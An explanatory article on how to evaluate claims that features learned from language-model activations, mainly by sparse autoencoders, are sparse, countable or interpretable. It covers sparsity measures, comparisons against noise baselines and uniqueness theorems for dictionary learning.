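# How to judge claims that learned features are sparse or interpretable

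## What is claimed when features are called sparse, countable or interpretable

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector holds 2,304 numbers. Everything the model does next depends on these numbers, but nobody chose what they should represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained networks compute, rewrite activation vectors as combinations of simpler parts called features. A feature might mark that the text is in Arabic, or that the current word names a country.

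After finding features, researchers usually describe them in general terms. They report that only a few dozen are active on any one token, that a layer contains a certain number of them, or that most have a meaning people can recognise. How much we can learn from such a report depends on what the researchers mean by a feature and how their method finds one.

### Directions and superposition

The obvious candidates for features are neurons, the hidden units in a model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP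 requests and Korean text.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered an explanation. They treat a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors, which need not line up with any single neuron, and an activation vector as a weighted sum of such directions:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M = Σ z_i a_i

Here x is the activation vector, a_i is the direction of feature i, and z_i is how strongly that feature is active, with zero meaning absent. For example, *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) suggests that the vector for the token "Canada" might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The linear representation hypothesis is that activations are sums of this kind. Only the last step, adding the directions, is linear, since detecting that a text concerns Canada may take a very nonlinear computation.

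A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, so when one is active, every feature with an overlapping direction looks slightly active too. If each feature is rarely active, two overlapping ones are seldom active together, and there is little interference. Elhage and colleagues showed this effect in a tiny network that had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it stored more than two, along overlapping directions.

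*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea to studies of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, from 2016 onwards. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) says that if the idea is right, there should be far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features.

All this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features, so they are weak evidence of superposition. The survey also lists representations that single directions describe badly, and concludes that linearity is a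 useful approximation in some settings. Linearity also does not imply sparsity, since a vector could be an exact sum of feature directions with most of the features active at once. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) therefore treats the two as separate assumptions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Even if the hypothesis holds, a researcher sees only the activation vectors and must infer both the directions a_i and the strengths z_i. This problem is called dictionary learning, and neuroscientists and engineers have studied it since the 1990s with natural images and other signals. The dictionary is the full set of directions, and its size is the number of directions.

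The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common tool for the job. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector and computes a strength for every unit in the dictionary, z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ is a function that turns negative values, and in some designs small positive ones, into zero. The decoder adds the directions back up, x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec, and the columns of W_dec are the learned feature directions. Training adjusts both parts to make this loss small, averaged over many activation vectors:

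loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

The squared error falls as the reconstruction gets more accurate. The L1 penalty grows with activity, and the coefficient λ sets its weight. A direct count of active units would seem a more natural penalty, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. The L1 penalty has side effects. An SAE could reduce it by making every strength tiny and every direction long, so trainers usually fix the length of each direction at one. The penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that are plainly present.

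Older dictionary-learning methods solve a new optimisation problem for each vector, whereas an SAE runs the same encoder on all of them, which takes little enough compute for very large datasets. Bricken and colleagues also preferred SAEs because a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

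Later designs control the number of active units more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch, an average of k per input, so one input may use more than k units and another fewer. After training, a single threshold replaces the ranking. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each unit, sets strengths below it to zero, and keeps a sparsity penalty in the loss.

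Researchers usually describe the result with three numbers. Dictionary size is one. L0 is the average number of units active on an input. Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the activation vectors survives in the reconstruction, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

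where E stands for the average over the data. The value is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average vector every time.

SAEs have several alternatives. A transcoder is a sparse network that reproduces a layer's output from the layer's input, so its units describe what the layer does rather than what one vector contains. Neurons are already part of the model, so they need no fitting. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in order of how much variance each captures, and it can find no more directions than there are dimensions. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose strengths are statistically independent. K-means clustering sorts the vectors into k groups and replaces each vector with the centre of its group, so exactly one unit is active on every input.

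### Three claims that come apart

The statement "the model has sparse, interpretable features" combines three claims, about how many units each input needs, what the complete set of units is, and what the units mean. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Google's *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, which accompanies a large public release of SAEs, starts from the premise that sparse combinations of dictionary vectors approximate many internal activations well. Deng and colleagues say more exactly that a typical activation vector of d numbers needs only k features, with k much smaller than d. The zeros that make the combination sparse are in the list of feature strengths; the activation vector itself need not contain any, as Barez and colleagues point out.

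A sparsity claim is empty without a dictionary size and a reconstruction error. Any d linearly independent directions can reconstruct every d-dimensional activation vector exactly if all of them may be active. A dictionary with one entry for every vector in the dataset can also reconstruct each vector exactly, using a single active unit, but that isn't a discovery about the network. The sparsity claim is false if, at the same dictionary size, activation vectors are no easier to reconstruct from a few units than data of the same dimension with no sparse structure, because the sparsity then comes from the method. It is also false if a good reconstruction always needs close to d active units.

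The claim that features can be counted is stronger. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). The question "how many features does this layer have?" has an answer only for such a set. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend a version of this view, arguing that under suitable conditions one definite set of atomic features underlies the representations.

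Leask and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of counting features with a network that represents coloured shapes, in three colours and three shapes. One dictionary has six units, one for each colour and one for each shape, and describes a blue square with two of them. Another has nine units, one for each combination, and describes a blue square with one. Both reconstruct every input. The nine-unit dictionary is larger but sparser, so a penalty on activity favours it even if the network stores colour and shape separately. Whether one counts six features or nine depends on whether one values a smaller dictionary or fewer active units.

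Two dictionaries with different units that did equally well on accuracy, size and description length would refute uniqueness. A supposedly basic unit that splits into others refutes atomicity for that dictionary. Leask and colleagues report such cases, including a unit for "Einstein" that decomposed into units for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Retraining an SAE also changes many of its features, but the implications are less clear. This counts against treating any one dictionary as the true list of features, but such a list could still exist, because an imperfect method could miss it. Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries too small for the full set should recover only its most common members. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, but they remain uncertain whether canonical units exist.

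Features are called interpretable when a person can state what each one means. The stated meaning has to predict something, or any feature would qualify. Bricken and colleagues tested a feature that they thought marked Arabic script. They checked whether the text was in Arabic script when the feature was active (specificity) and whether the feature was active when the text was in Arabic script (sensitivity). Arabic script made up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active, so looking only at the strongest examples would have made the description seem more accurate than it was. Sensitivity was less consistent, as the feature missed several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", and a different feature was active in exactly those places.

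A description is false if it fails to predict activity on new inputs, including weak activity. Bricken and colleagues also wanted it to fit the unit's effects, and found that deleting the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This second test is useful because an SAE is trained only on activation vectors, so its features could reflect patterns in the training text that the network doesn't use. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise says that SAEs may recover features the network uses, or may merely impose coordinates that make its activity easier to describe.

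Readable units are poor evidence for the other two claims. Deng and colleagues object that earlier work judged its decompositions by how easily people could describe the features, which is a weak test of whether linearity and sparsity hold, and networks with random weights also yield readable features. Sparse units need not be readable either. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, the sparsest arrangement possible, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Training can favour a neuron with two meanings because it gives a lower loss. Suppose four equally common contexts, A to D, each determine a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If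 it is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. There may also be real features that nobody can name, since, as Barez and colleagues note, a network's concepts need not match any human category.

### Sparsity that the method imposes

The choice of k sets the L0 of a TopK SAE. With k = 32, no input can have more than 32 active units, whether the vectors come from a language model or a random number generator. Papers often report the L0 of an SAE as though it were a measurement of the model, which is wrong for a TopK SAE.

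The mistake is easier to make with an L1 or JumpReLU SAE, because the L0 emerges from training instead of being set directly. But it depends on the penalty coefficient λ, which trainers adjust until they get the L0 they want. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observe that anyone who trains an SAE has to decide on a target L0, directly or through the penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) notes that replacing the penalty with a fixed k only swaps one setting for another. Some file names include this choice. For example, "layer_12_width_16k_l0_small", an SAE in Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* release, is named for its layer, its dictionary size and the choice of a low L0.

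An experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso shows that L0 can reflect the experimenter's choice rather than the data. They generated data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained BatchTopK SAEs on the same data with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18. Someone who saw only the finished SAEs and read L0 as a property of the data would have drawn three different conclusions about how many features were active on average.

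Once L0 is fixed, only the quality of the reconstruction can still depend on the data, so evidence of sparsity has to come from there. Deng and colleagues ran one sparse-coding procedure on the token embeddings of several language models and on Gaussian noise. The embeddings were much sparser than the noise on a measure that combines reconstruction error with the total strength of the active features. They could have turned out no sparser, so the result supports the sparsity claim. It doesn't support the counting claim, because a good sparse reconstruction can use the wrong features. On synthetic data, Korznikov and colleagues found SAEs that explained about 71% of the variance but recovered less than a tenth of the true features.

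## Measures of sparsity and what they detect

L0 suits SAEs because their encoders set most strengths to exactly zero. Neurons are seldom exactly zero, so a count of non-zero neurons on one token may include nearly all of them. To call such activity sparse, researchers need a measure that distinguishes a few large values from many small ones. Hurley and Rickard note in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) that the literature uses dozens of measures, and they compare fifteen of the most common. Which of two patterns counts as sparser can depend on the measure used.

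### Counting units and measuring concentration

Let c₁, …, c_N be the strengths of N units on one input, ignoring minus signs. L0 is the number of strengths that are not zero. The L1/L2 ratio compares two ways of adding the strengths up:

L1/L2 = Σ c_j / √(Σ c_j²)

If m units are equally strong and the rest are silent, the ratio is √m. It therefore runs from 1, for a single active unit, to √N, when all units are equally active. Hoyer's index converts the ratio to a scale from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one active unit):

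Hoyer = (√N − L1/L2) / (√N − 1)

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. If c_(1) is the smallest strength and c_(N) the largest, then

Gini = 1 − 2 Σ_k (c_(k) / Σ c_j) × (N − k + ½) / N

This is 0 when all units are equal and approaches 1 when one unit among many has all the activity.

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, meaning how much of its variation comes from extreme values. It normally keeps the signs of the values:

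kurtosis = mean of (c − c̄)⁴ / [mean of (c − c̄)²]²

where c̄ is the mean. A Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. Some authors subtract 3 and report the excess, so that a Gaussian scores 0.

Two lists of ten strengths show how far the measures can diverge. List A has one strength of 10 and nine of 0.1. List B has three strengths of 3 and seven zeros.

| Measure | List A | List B | Sparser list |
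|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 10 | 3 | B |
| L1/L2 | 1.09 | 1.73 | A |
| Hoyer | 0.96 | 0.66 | A |
| Gini | 0.82 | 0.70 | A |
| Kurtosis | 8.1 | 1.8 | A |

L0 gives a strength of 0.1 the same weight as a strength of 10. That is reasonable if someone has to read a description of every active unit, which means ten descriptions for A and three for B. The other measures depend on how concentrated the activity is. The largest strength alone accounts for 99.9% of the sum of squares in A, but only a third of it in B.

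One could instead count the strengths above some threshold, but the count then depends on the threshold chosen. List A has ten active units if the threshold is 0.05 and one if it is 0.2. Hurley and Rickard regard this dependence as a defect, and they consider plain L0 completely inappropriate for noisy data, where hardly any values are exactly zero.

The L1 penalty used to train SAEs, equivalent to a Laplace prior on the strengths, is also a poor measure of sparsity because it depends on scale. L1 is 10.9 for list A and 9 for list B, so B looks sparser. Doubling every strength in B raises its L1 to 18, which makes A look sparser even though B's pattern of activity hasn't changed. This matters less during training, when the directions have a fixed length, but comparing L1 between two layers whose activations differ in scale would mostly measure that difference.

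### Six criteria for a measure

Hurley and Rickard judged the measures by six criteria, each describing a change to a list of strengths and how a measure should respond. Four of the criteria come from research on wealth inequality, which explains some of their names. The last column of the table covers L0, L1/L2, Hoyer, Gini and kurtosis.

| Criterion | Change to the strengths | Sparsity should | Measures that fail |
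|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move some strength from a stronger unit to a weaker one, leaving the stronger one ahead | Fall | L0, kurtosis |
| Scaling | Multiply every strength by the same positive number | Stay the same | None |
| Rising tide | Add the same amount to every strength | Fall | L0 |
| Cloning | Join the list to an exact copy of itself | Stay the same | L0, L1/L2, Hoyer, kurtosis |
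| Bill Gates | Make one already very strong unit stronger still | Rise | L0 |
| Babies | Add silent units | Rise | L1/L2, kurtosis |

The Gini index is the only one of the fifteen measures that passes all six criteria. Hoyer's index fails only cloning, and the L1 penalty passes only rising tide. Hurley and Rickard mark L1/L2 as failing rising tide, but this is an algebra mistake. They prove that Hoyer's index passes, and with a fixed number of units it rises exactly when L1/L2 falls, so L1/L2 must pass too.

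Some results in the table depend on which version of the measure is used. For L0, Hurley and Rickard count the zeros, so adding silent units raises sparsity. SAE papers count the active units, so adding silent units changes nothing. For kurtosis, Hurley and Rickard divide the sum of fourth powers by the square of the sum of squares, without taking means. Using means would fix the failures on cloning and babies, but not the one on Robin Hood. For example, this kurtosis rises when the strengths (0.3, 1, 2) become (0.31, 0.99, 2), even though they are now slightly more equal. If the mean is also subtracted, as in the usual formula, kurtosis can't detect a rising tide, because adding a constant to every value leaves it unchanged.

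Gini's perfect score is weak evidence that it is the better measure, because the criteria overlap. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure satisfying Robin Hood and Scaling also satisfies Bill Gates, and that any measure satisfying Cloning as well also satisfies Babies. Gini's only advantage over Hoyer on these criteria is that it satisfies Cloning, which they admit is debatable for some uses. When the number of units is fixed, both measures meet every criterion that applies.

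Cloning matters when researchers compare dictionaries or models of different sizes. Joining list A to a copy of itself lowers its Hoyer index from 0.96 to 0.84, while its Gini index stays at 0.82. The difference between a count and a share also affects studies that measure sparsity by removing neurons, such as *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

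### Sparsity across units and across inputs

All of these indices summarise a list of numbers, which can be a row or a column from a table of activations with one row per input and one column per unit. A row contains all units' responses to one input, and neuroscientists call its sparsity population sparseness. A column contains one unit's responses to all inputs, and they call its sparsity lifetime sparseness. The same formula can measure both. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, for example, applies a rescaled version of L1/L2 both to one unit's responses to many stimuli and to many units' responses to one stimulus.

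For simple counts, the two kinds of sparsity agree on average. If an SAE has 16,384 units and an L0 of 50, the average unit must be active on 50/16,384 of the inputs, or about 0.3%. But the average can hide large differences between units, so a low L0 doesn't guarantee that every unit is selective. Twenty of the 50 active units could be the same on every input, leaving only 30 to distinguish one input from another. SAEs do contain units of roughly this kind. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies units in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and argues that they are not a flaw.

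Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, illustrated the problem by simulating two populations of 100 neurons. In one, each stimulus activated a different random set of neurons. In the other, every stimulus produced the same pattern, so the responses carried no information about the stimulus. The excess kurtosis across neurons was 1.705 in both. To distinguish the two cases, they computed the average correlation between the population's responses to different stimuli, which is 0 in the first simulation and 1 in the second. In recordings from several areas of macaque cortex, this correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.98, so much of the sparseness measured there in earlier studies may have come from some neurons always being more active than others.

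The same check would be easy to run on an SAE. A unit that is active at the same strength on every input adds one to L0, even though the decoder's constant term b_dec could make the same contribution to the output.

### What high kurtosis can mean

Kurtosis has long been used in this field because sparse activity often has heavy tails. A unit that is usually silent and occasionally strong spends most of its time near zero and sometimes takes an extreme value. But kurtosis is only loosely related to sparsity. A unit that is either on or off has a kurtosis above 3, the value for a Gaussian, only if it is on for less than about 21% of inputs (or more than 79%). In list B, seven of the ten strengths are zero, but the kurtosis is only 1.8.

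The opposite mistake, inferring sparse features from heavy tails, is more common. *Statistics of Deep Generated Images* (2017) reports that almost any filter (a set of weights for adding up the brightness of nearby pixels) gives heavy-tailed responses to natural images if its weights sum to zero. The paper uses filters with random weights, because the heavy tails are a property of the images and don't depend on the choice of filter. This counts against treating high kurtosis as a sign that a filter has picked out something meaningful, an idea that follows from some neuroscientists' proposal that cells in the visual cortex are tuned to give heavy-tailed responses to natural scenes.

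Variation in contrast is enough to produce this effect. A patch of clear sky gives weak responses to every filter, and a patch of foliage gives strong ones. Suppose that within any one kind of patch the responses are Gaussian, with a spread s that differs between patches. Over all patches,

kurtosis = 3 × E[s⁴] / (E[s²])²

and this exceeds 3 whenever s varies. If half the patches have a spread of 1 and half a spread of 3, the kurtosis is 3 × 41/25, or about 4.9, for every filter. *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010) gives a similar explanation for images of overlapping objects, in which narrow and broad distributions combine into one with heavy tails.

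High kurtosis in even one direction rules out a Gaussian model of the data, because any weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian. It doesn't show that the direction is a feature. For that, the direction's kurtosis would have to exceed that of random directions through the same data.

Heavy tails in language models can also come from outliers, a few coordinates of the activation vectors that are often far larger than the rest and that engineers try to remove. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) detects them by computing kurtosis across the coordinates of a single activation vector. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) uses a version of kurtosis that is 1 when all coordinates are equally large and d, the number of coordinates, when one dominates. (The "features" in that title are coordinates, not learned directions.) *When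 Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) finds higher kurtosis in early layers than in deeper ones and interprets it as a sign of more outliers. Someone looking for sparse features could interpret the same numbers as evidence that early layers are sparser.

Kurtosis also depends on how many units a researcher samples, since a small sample rarely includes extreme values. In one set of recordings from visual cortex, Lehky and colleagues measured an excess kurtosis of about 2.2 across 66 neurons and −0.7 across populations of ten. When they reduced the larger population to ten, the two values agreed closely.

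### Testing language models against data that are not sparse

A sparsity value means little without a reference to compare it with, however good the index. In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, Berkes, White and Fiser attribute the inconclusive evidence on sparse coding in the brain to a lack of reference values. They looked for references in ferrets of different ages and in rats under different levels of anaesthesia. A system's measured sparsity can also fall as it learns a sparse code, as *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* shows.

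With language models, Deng and colleagues could create the missing reference values by generating artificial data. They wanted a measure that ignores the overall scale of the activations, changes smoothly when the activations change slightly, and equals k when k features are fully active. They tried four. For each they first fitted a dictionary by minimising the same loss as an SAE with an L1 penalty:

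- L0;
- the final value of the loss;
- the average coefficient norm, which is the average L1 of the strengths divided by their average maximum;
- the normalised loss, which is the final loss divided by λ times the average maximum strength.

The third measure is 10.9/10, or 1.09, on list A and 9/3, or 3, on list B. The normalised loss adds a term for reconstruction error to this measure, so a dictionary can't look sparse simply by leaving units out and reconstructing badly.

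To calibrate the measures, Deng and colleagues generated vectors of 256 numbers from 1,024 random directions. They gave each active feature a strength between 0 and 1, added a little noise, and fitted a dictionary of 2,048 units. Since the average strength was one half, they took half the number of active features as the correct value. The average coefficient norm and the normalised loss followed the correct value closely up to about 20, then levelled off. A result near the plateau therefore shows only that the data are not very sparse. L0 was too high, and the final loss could not be compared with the correct value because it changes with the scale of the data.

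They also tested whether the measures could distinguish sparse data from three kinds of data without sparse linear structure: Gaussian noise, Gaussian noise with each vector rescaled so that the lengths had very heavy tails, and vectors whose every entry was randomly +1 or −1, up to scaling. The average coefficient norm and the normalised loss separated all three from the sparse data. The final loss did not reliably separate the Gaussian noise from the sparse data, and L0 did not reliably separate the rescaled noise.

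The rescaled noise on which L0 failed has the same structure as images with varying contrast. It has heavy tails in every direction but no features. L0 probably failed because Deng and colleagues set λ to about a tenth of the largest strength. When a few vectors are enormous, a penalty of that size sets most of the strengths in all the others to zero, so the typical vector has few active units.

They then applied the normalised loss to real models. The first test covered the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before any processing) of small BERT models, TinyStories models and models of the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. The decompositions explained over 90% of the variance. In every model, the normalised loss was far below the value for Gaussian noise and within the range where the calibration had been accurate. The number of active features grew with the embedding size,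 but more slowly.

For later layers, they ran four BERT models on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and kept at least 98% of the variance. All layers were sparse by this measure. The embeddings were generally the sparsest, and sparsity fell through the middle of the network before rising again towards the end. This ranking of layers is weaker evidence than the comparison with noise, because each model used a single λ for all its layers to avoid having to adapt it. If activations grow from one layer to the next, the penalty becomes relatively lighter and more units can stay active.

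The Gaussian comparison does not show what kind of structure the embeddings have. Deng and colleagues used a standard Gaussian, which varies equally in all directions. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, and that alone makes them easier to reconstruct from a few units. Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the embeddings would be a stricter control. Data in tight clusters would also be easier to reconstruct than the noise, since one unit per cluster could describe each vector, even if no vector was a sum of several features. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these embeddings have structure a sparse dictionary can exploit, but weaker evidence that this structure is a sum of a few separate features.

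### When many features look like noise

Sparse data can also fail the test. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent contributions of similar size is close to Gaussian, whatever their individual distributions. For m equal contributions, the excess kurtosis of the sum is 1/m times that of a single one. If hundreds of features are active on every input, their sum is close to Gaussian in almost every direction, so a method that searches for non-Gaussian directions has little signal to detect.

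Chen, De and Servedio (2019), in *Testing noisy linear functions for sparsity*, prove a related limit for an easier problem. The task is to decide whether an unknown vector w has at most k non-zero entries, given examples of a vector x of n numbers and a value y = w·x + noise. If the entries of x are independent draws from one non-Gaussian distribution and the distribution of the noise is known, the number of examples needed does not grow with n. The test can use statistics of y related to its kurtosis. The fourth-order one contains the sum of the w_i⁴, which for a w of unit length is 1 if a single entry is non-zero and 1/n if all are equal. When x is Gaussian, these statistics are zero, and the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to log n.

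A large total number of features can also hide them, even if few are active at once. Suppose features point in random directions in 256 dimensions, and an average of ten are active on each input, all at the same strength. The excess kurtosis along a random direction is about 0.3. With 1,024 features, it is about 4 along a true feature's direction, so the feature stands out. With 65,536 features, it is only about 0.4, because each feature appears on one input in 6,500 instead of one in 100, while the interference from the others is as strong as before. With still more features, almost every input combines directions that hardly ever recur, and the data look nearly the same along every direction.

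Deng and colleagues warn that their measures may deteriorate for this reason, but they did not test far enough to see it happen. When they doubled the number of true features to 2,048, eight times the dimension, the measures still worked and were accurate over a wider range, up to about 32. Real layers may have far more features for their size, and the largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had 256 units per neuron. If such a layer scored no better than Gaussian noise with a much smaller dictionary, that would be evidence against a sparse description the size of the smaller dictionary, but a larger set of sparse features could still exist.

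## Theorems on when a sparse decomposition is unique

A sparse reconstruction can be accurate and still use the wrong features, so it matters whether more than one set of features could fit the data. Mathematicians have studied an idealised version of this problem, in which the vectors really are sums of a few true features. They ask whether a different dictionary could produce the same vectors with equally few active units. If none could, there is one right set of features to find, and it makes sense to count them.

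### Dictionaries of known size and sparsity

Suppose that M true features generate the data, at most K of them are active in any one vector, and the researcher knows M and K. Reordering the features, or doubling a direction's length and halving its strengths, always leaves the data unchanged. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, call a sparse coding unique if reordering and this kind of rescaling are the only changes possible. They prove uniqueness under one condition on the directions and another on the data.

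The directions must satisfy the spark condition, which is that two different lists of at most K strengths never give the same vector. This is equivalent to every 2K directions being linearly independent. For K = 2, the condition fails for the four directions from the tip of a square-based pyramid to the corners of its base. The directions to two opposite corners have the same sum as the directions to the other two, so a vector equal to that sum could contain either pair. Even someone who knew all four directions couldn't tell which features were active. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that almost every choice of directions satisfies the condition if the vectors have at least 2K dimensions. With 2,304 dimensions, K could be as high as 1,152.

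The theorems assume that every combination of K features occurs in the data many times and in varying proportions. If K is 2, the vectors containing features 1 and 2 spread over one plane, and those containing features 1 and 3 spread over another. Any other dictionary that fits the data must cover both planes with pairs of its own directions. The planes meet only along the direction of feature 1, so the other dictionary must contain that direction too.

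In 2006, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved uniqueness from K + 1 vectors for each combination of features, but they also placed conditions on the competing dictionary. Hillar and Sommer removed those conditions. Under their theorem, any method that reconstructs enough data exactly with K active units must have found the true features.

Lack of data is probably not the main obstacle to uniqueness. Having K + 1 vectors per combination of features is sufficient, but far fewer may do. With 16,384 features and 50 active at a time, that condition requires about 10¹⁴⁸ vectors, while Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion. Sakata and Kabashima (2012), in *Statistical Mechanics of Dictionary Learning*, estimated the typical requirement with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that gives good estimates but not rigorous proofs. They found that the number of vectors need only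 grow in proportion to dictionary size, if tiny errors are acceptable and the vectors have enough dimensions for the number of active features. For 16,384 features, 50 active and 2,304 dimensions, their formula gives about 60,000 vectors. It assumes random directions and equally common features, so a real model with many rare features would need more.

Garfinkle and Hillar also relax the conditions by allowing noise, and the error in the recovered directions grows in proportion to it. They don't require every combination of features to occur either, as long as every feature appears in equally many combinations and the combinations containing a given feature have no other feature in common. The coloured shapes of Leask and colleagues meet this requirement if the strengths vary. Blue, for example, occurs with each of the three shapes, and only blue is common to all three combinations.

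Their theorem also covers the case where a researcher overestimates the size of the dictionary. A dictionary needs at least six units to describe each coloured shape with two active units. A seven-unit dictionary that does this must contain at least four of the six true features, and an eight-unit one must contain at least two. With nine units, the theorem no longer guarantees that the dictionary contains any of them.

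Uniqueness does not make the features readable. Hillar and Sommer give an example in which a random matrix compresses patches of natural images to half their size before dictionary learning. The learned directions look like noise, but their strengths match those found on the full patches.

### Whether training finds the unique answer

These theorems describe dictionaries that fit the data, but a training algorithm may never reach one. Schnass (2018), in *Dictionary learning*, generated vectors from 48 features in 32 dimensions, with two features active in each vector, and ran a standard kind of algorithm from ten random starting points. The algorithm recovered 46 features in four runs and 44 in the other six. In every run, for every two features it missed, it learned another feature twice and a direction halfway between the two missing ones. Schnass sketches a proof that such solutions are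 stable, so running the algorithm for longer wouldn't help.

An SAE's simple encoder further limits what it can recover. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs fully recover the true features when those features are so rare that almost every vector contains only one. In general, SAEs don't recover them fully. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves recovery for denser data, but only for data drawn from the paper's own statistical model and for a special training algorithm that adjusts each unit's bias to control how often the unit is active. The proof therefore doesn't extend to SAEs trained in the usual way on a language model.

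### A postulate about language models

Peng and colleagues drop the assumption that the researcher knows M and K. They postulate a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis. For a given layer or embedding model, there are M unit vectors such that every input's vector is exactly a weighted sum of them, with nonnegative weights and at most K weights above zero. They call these unit vectors atomic features.

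The postulate also requires that one can work out the strengths from the vector. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the same three researchers had imposed a stronger requirement, that the next layer can read each feature with a linear function, and found that the number of features could still grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Here any function will do, provided that the directions satisfy a lower restricted isometry condition:

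‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries

A is the matrix whose columns are the directions, and γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The list v is the difference between two possible lists of K strengths. For the pyramid, v = (1, 1, −1, −1) gives Av = 0, so the condition fails. The spark condition requires only that Av is not zero, while this condition sets a minimum size for Av, so that a small error in the vector can't cause a large error in the strengths. Random directions very probably satisfy this condition if the number of dimensions is large enough compared with the logarithm of M.

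Nobody can check the condition on a large dictionary, because there are too many combinations of 2K directions. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) propose checking a two-sided version only on combinations that arise in practice, by taking the units active on one input together with those active on another. They report that the dictionaries of trained SAEs approximately satisfy this version. They also prove that, for some dictionaries, for any encoder there is another that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different units on some inputs, much as in the pyramid. Two training runs could therefore learn identical directions and still identify different features in the same text. Their positive results concern agreement between runs, since the true features of a real model are unknown.

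### Smaller exact dictionaries need twice as many active features

Theorem 1 compares the atomic dictionary with any other that reconstructs every input exactly and satisfies its own restricted isometry condition. It assumes that the features are "K-rich", meaning that every combination of K features occurs with strengths so varied that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains them all. Peng and colleagues then prove three things:

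- No exact dictionary, of any size, can manage with fewer than K active units on every input.
- An exact dictionary with M units and at most K active is the atomic one, apart from the order of its units.
- An exact dictionary with fewer than M units must use at least 2K active units on some input.

This gives the number of features, M, a definite meaning as the smallest size at which an exact dictionary can keep fewer than 2K units active. Larger dictionaries are also possible, because one can always add units that are never active.

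The coloured shapes can each be described with one active unit from the nine-unit dictionary or two from the six-unit dictionary. This does not contradict the theorem, because the count is ambiguous only when the data vary too little, as they do here. "Blue" and "square" always occur at the same strengths, so all blue squares have the same vector. If the two strengths varied independently, blue squares would spread over part of a plane, and one unit could not describe them all because it covers only a line.

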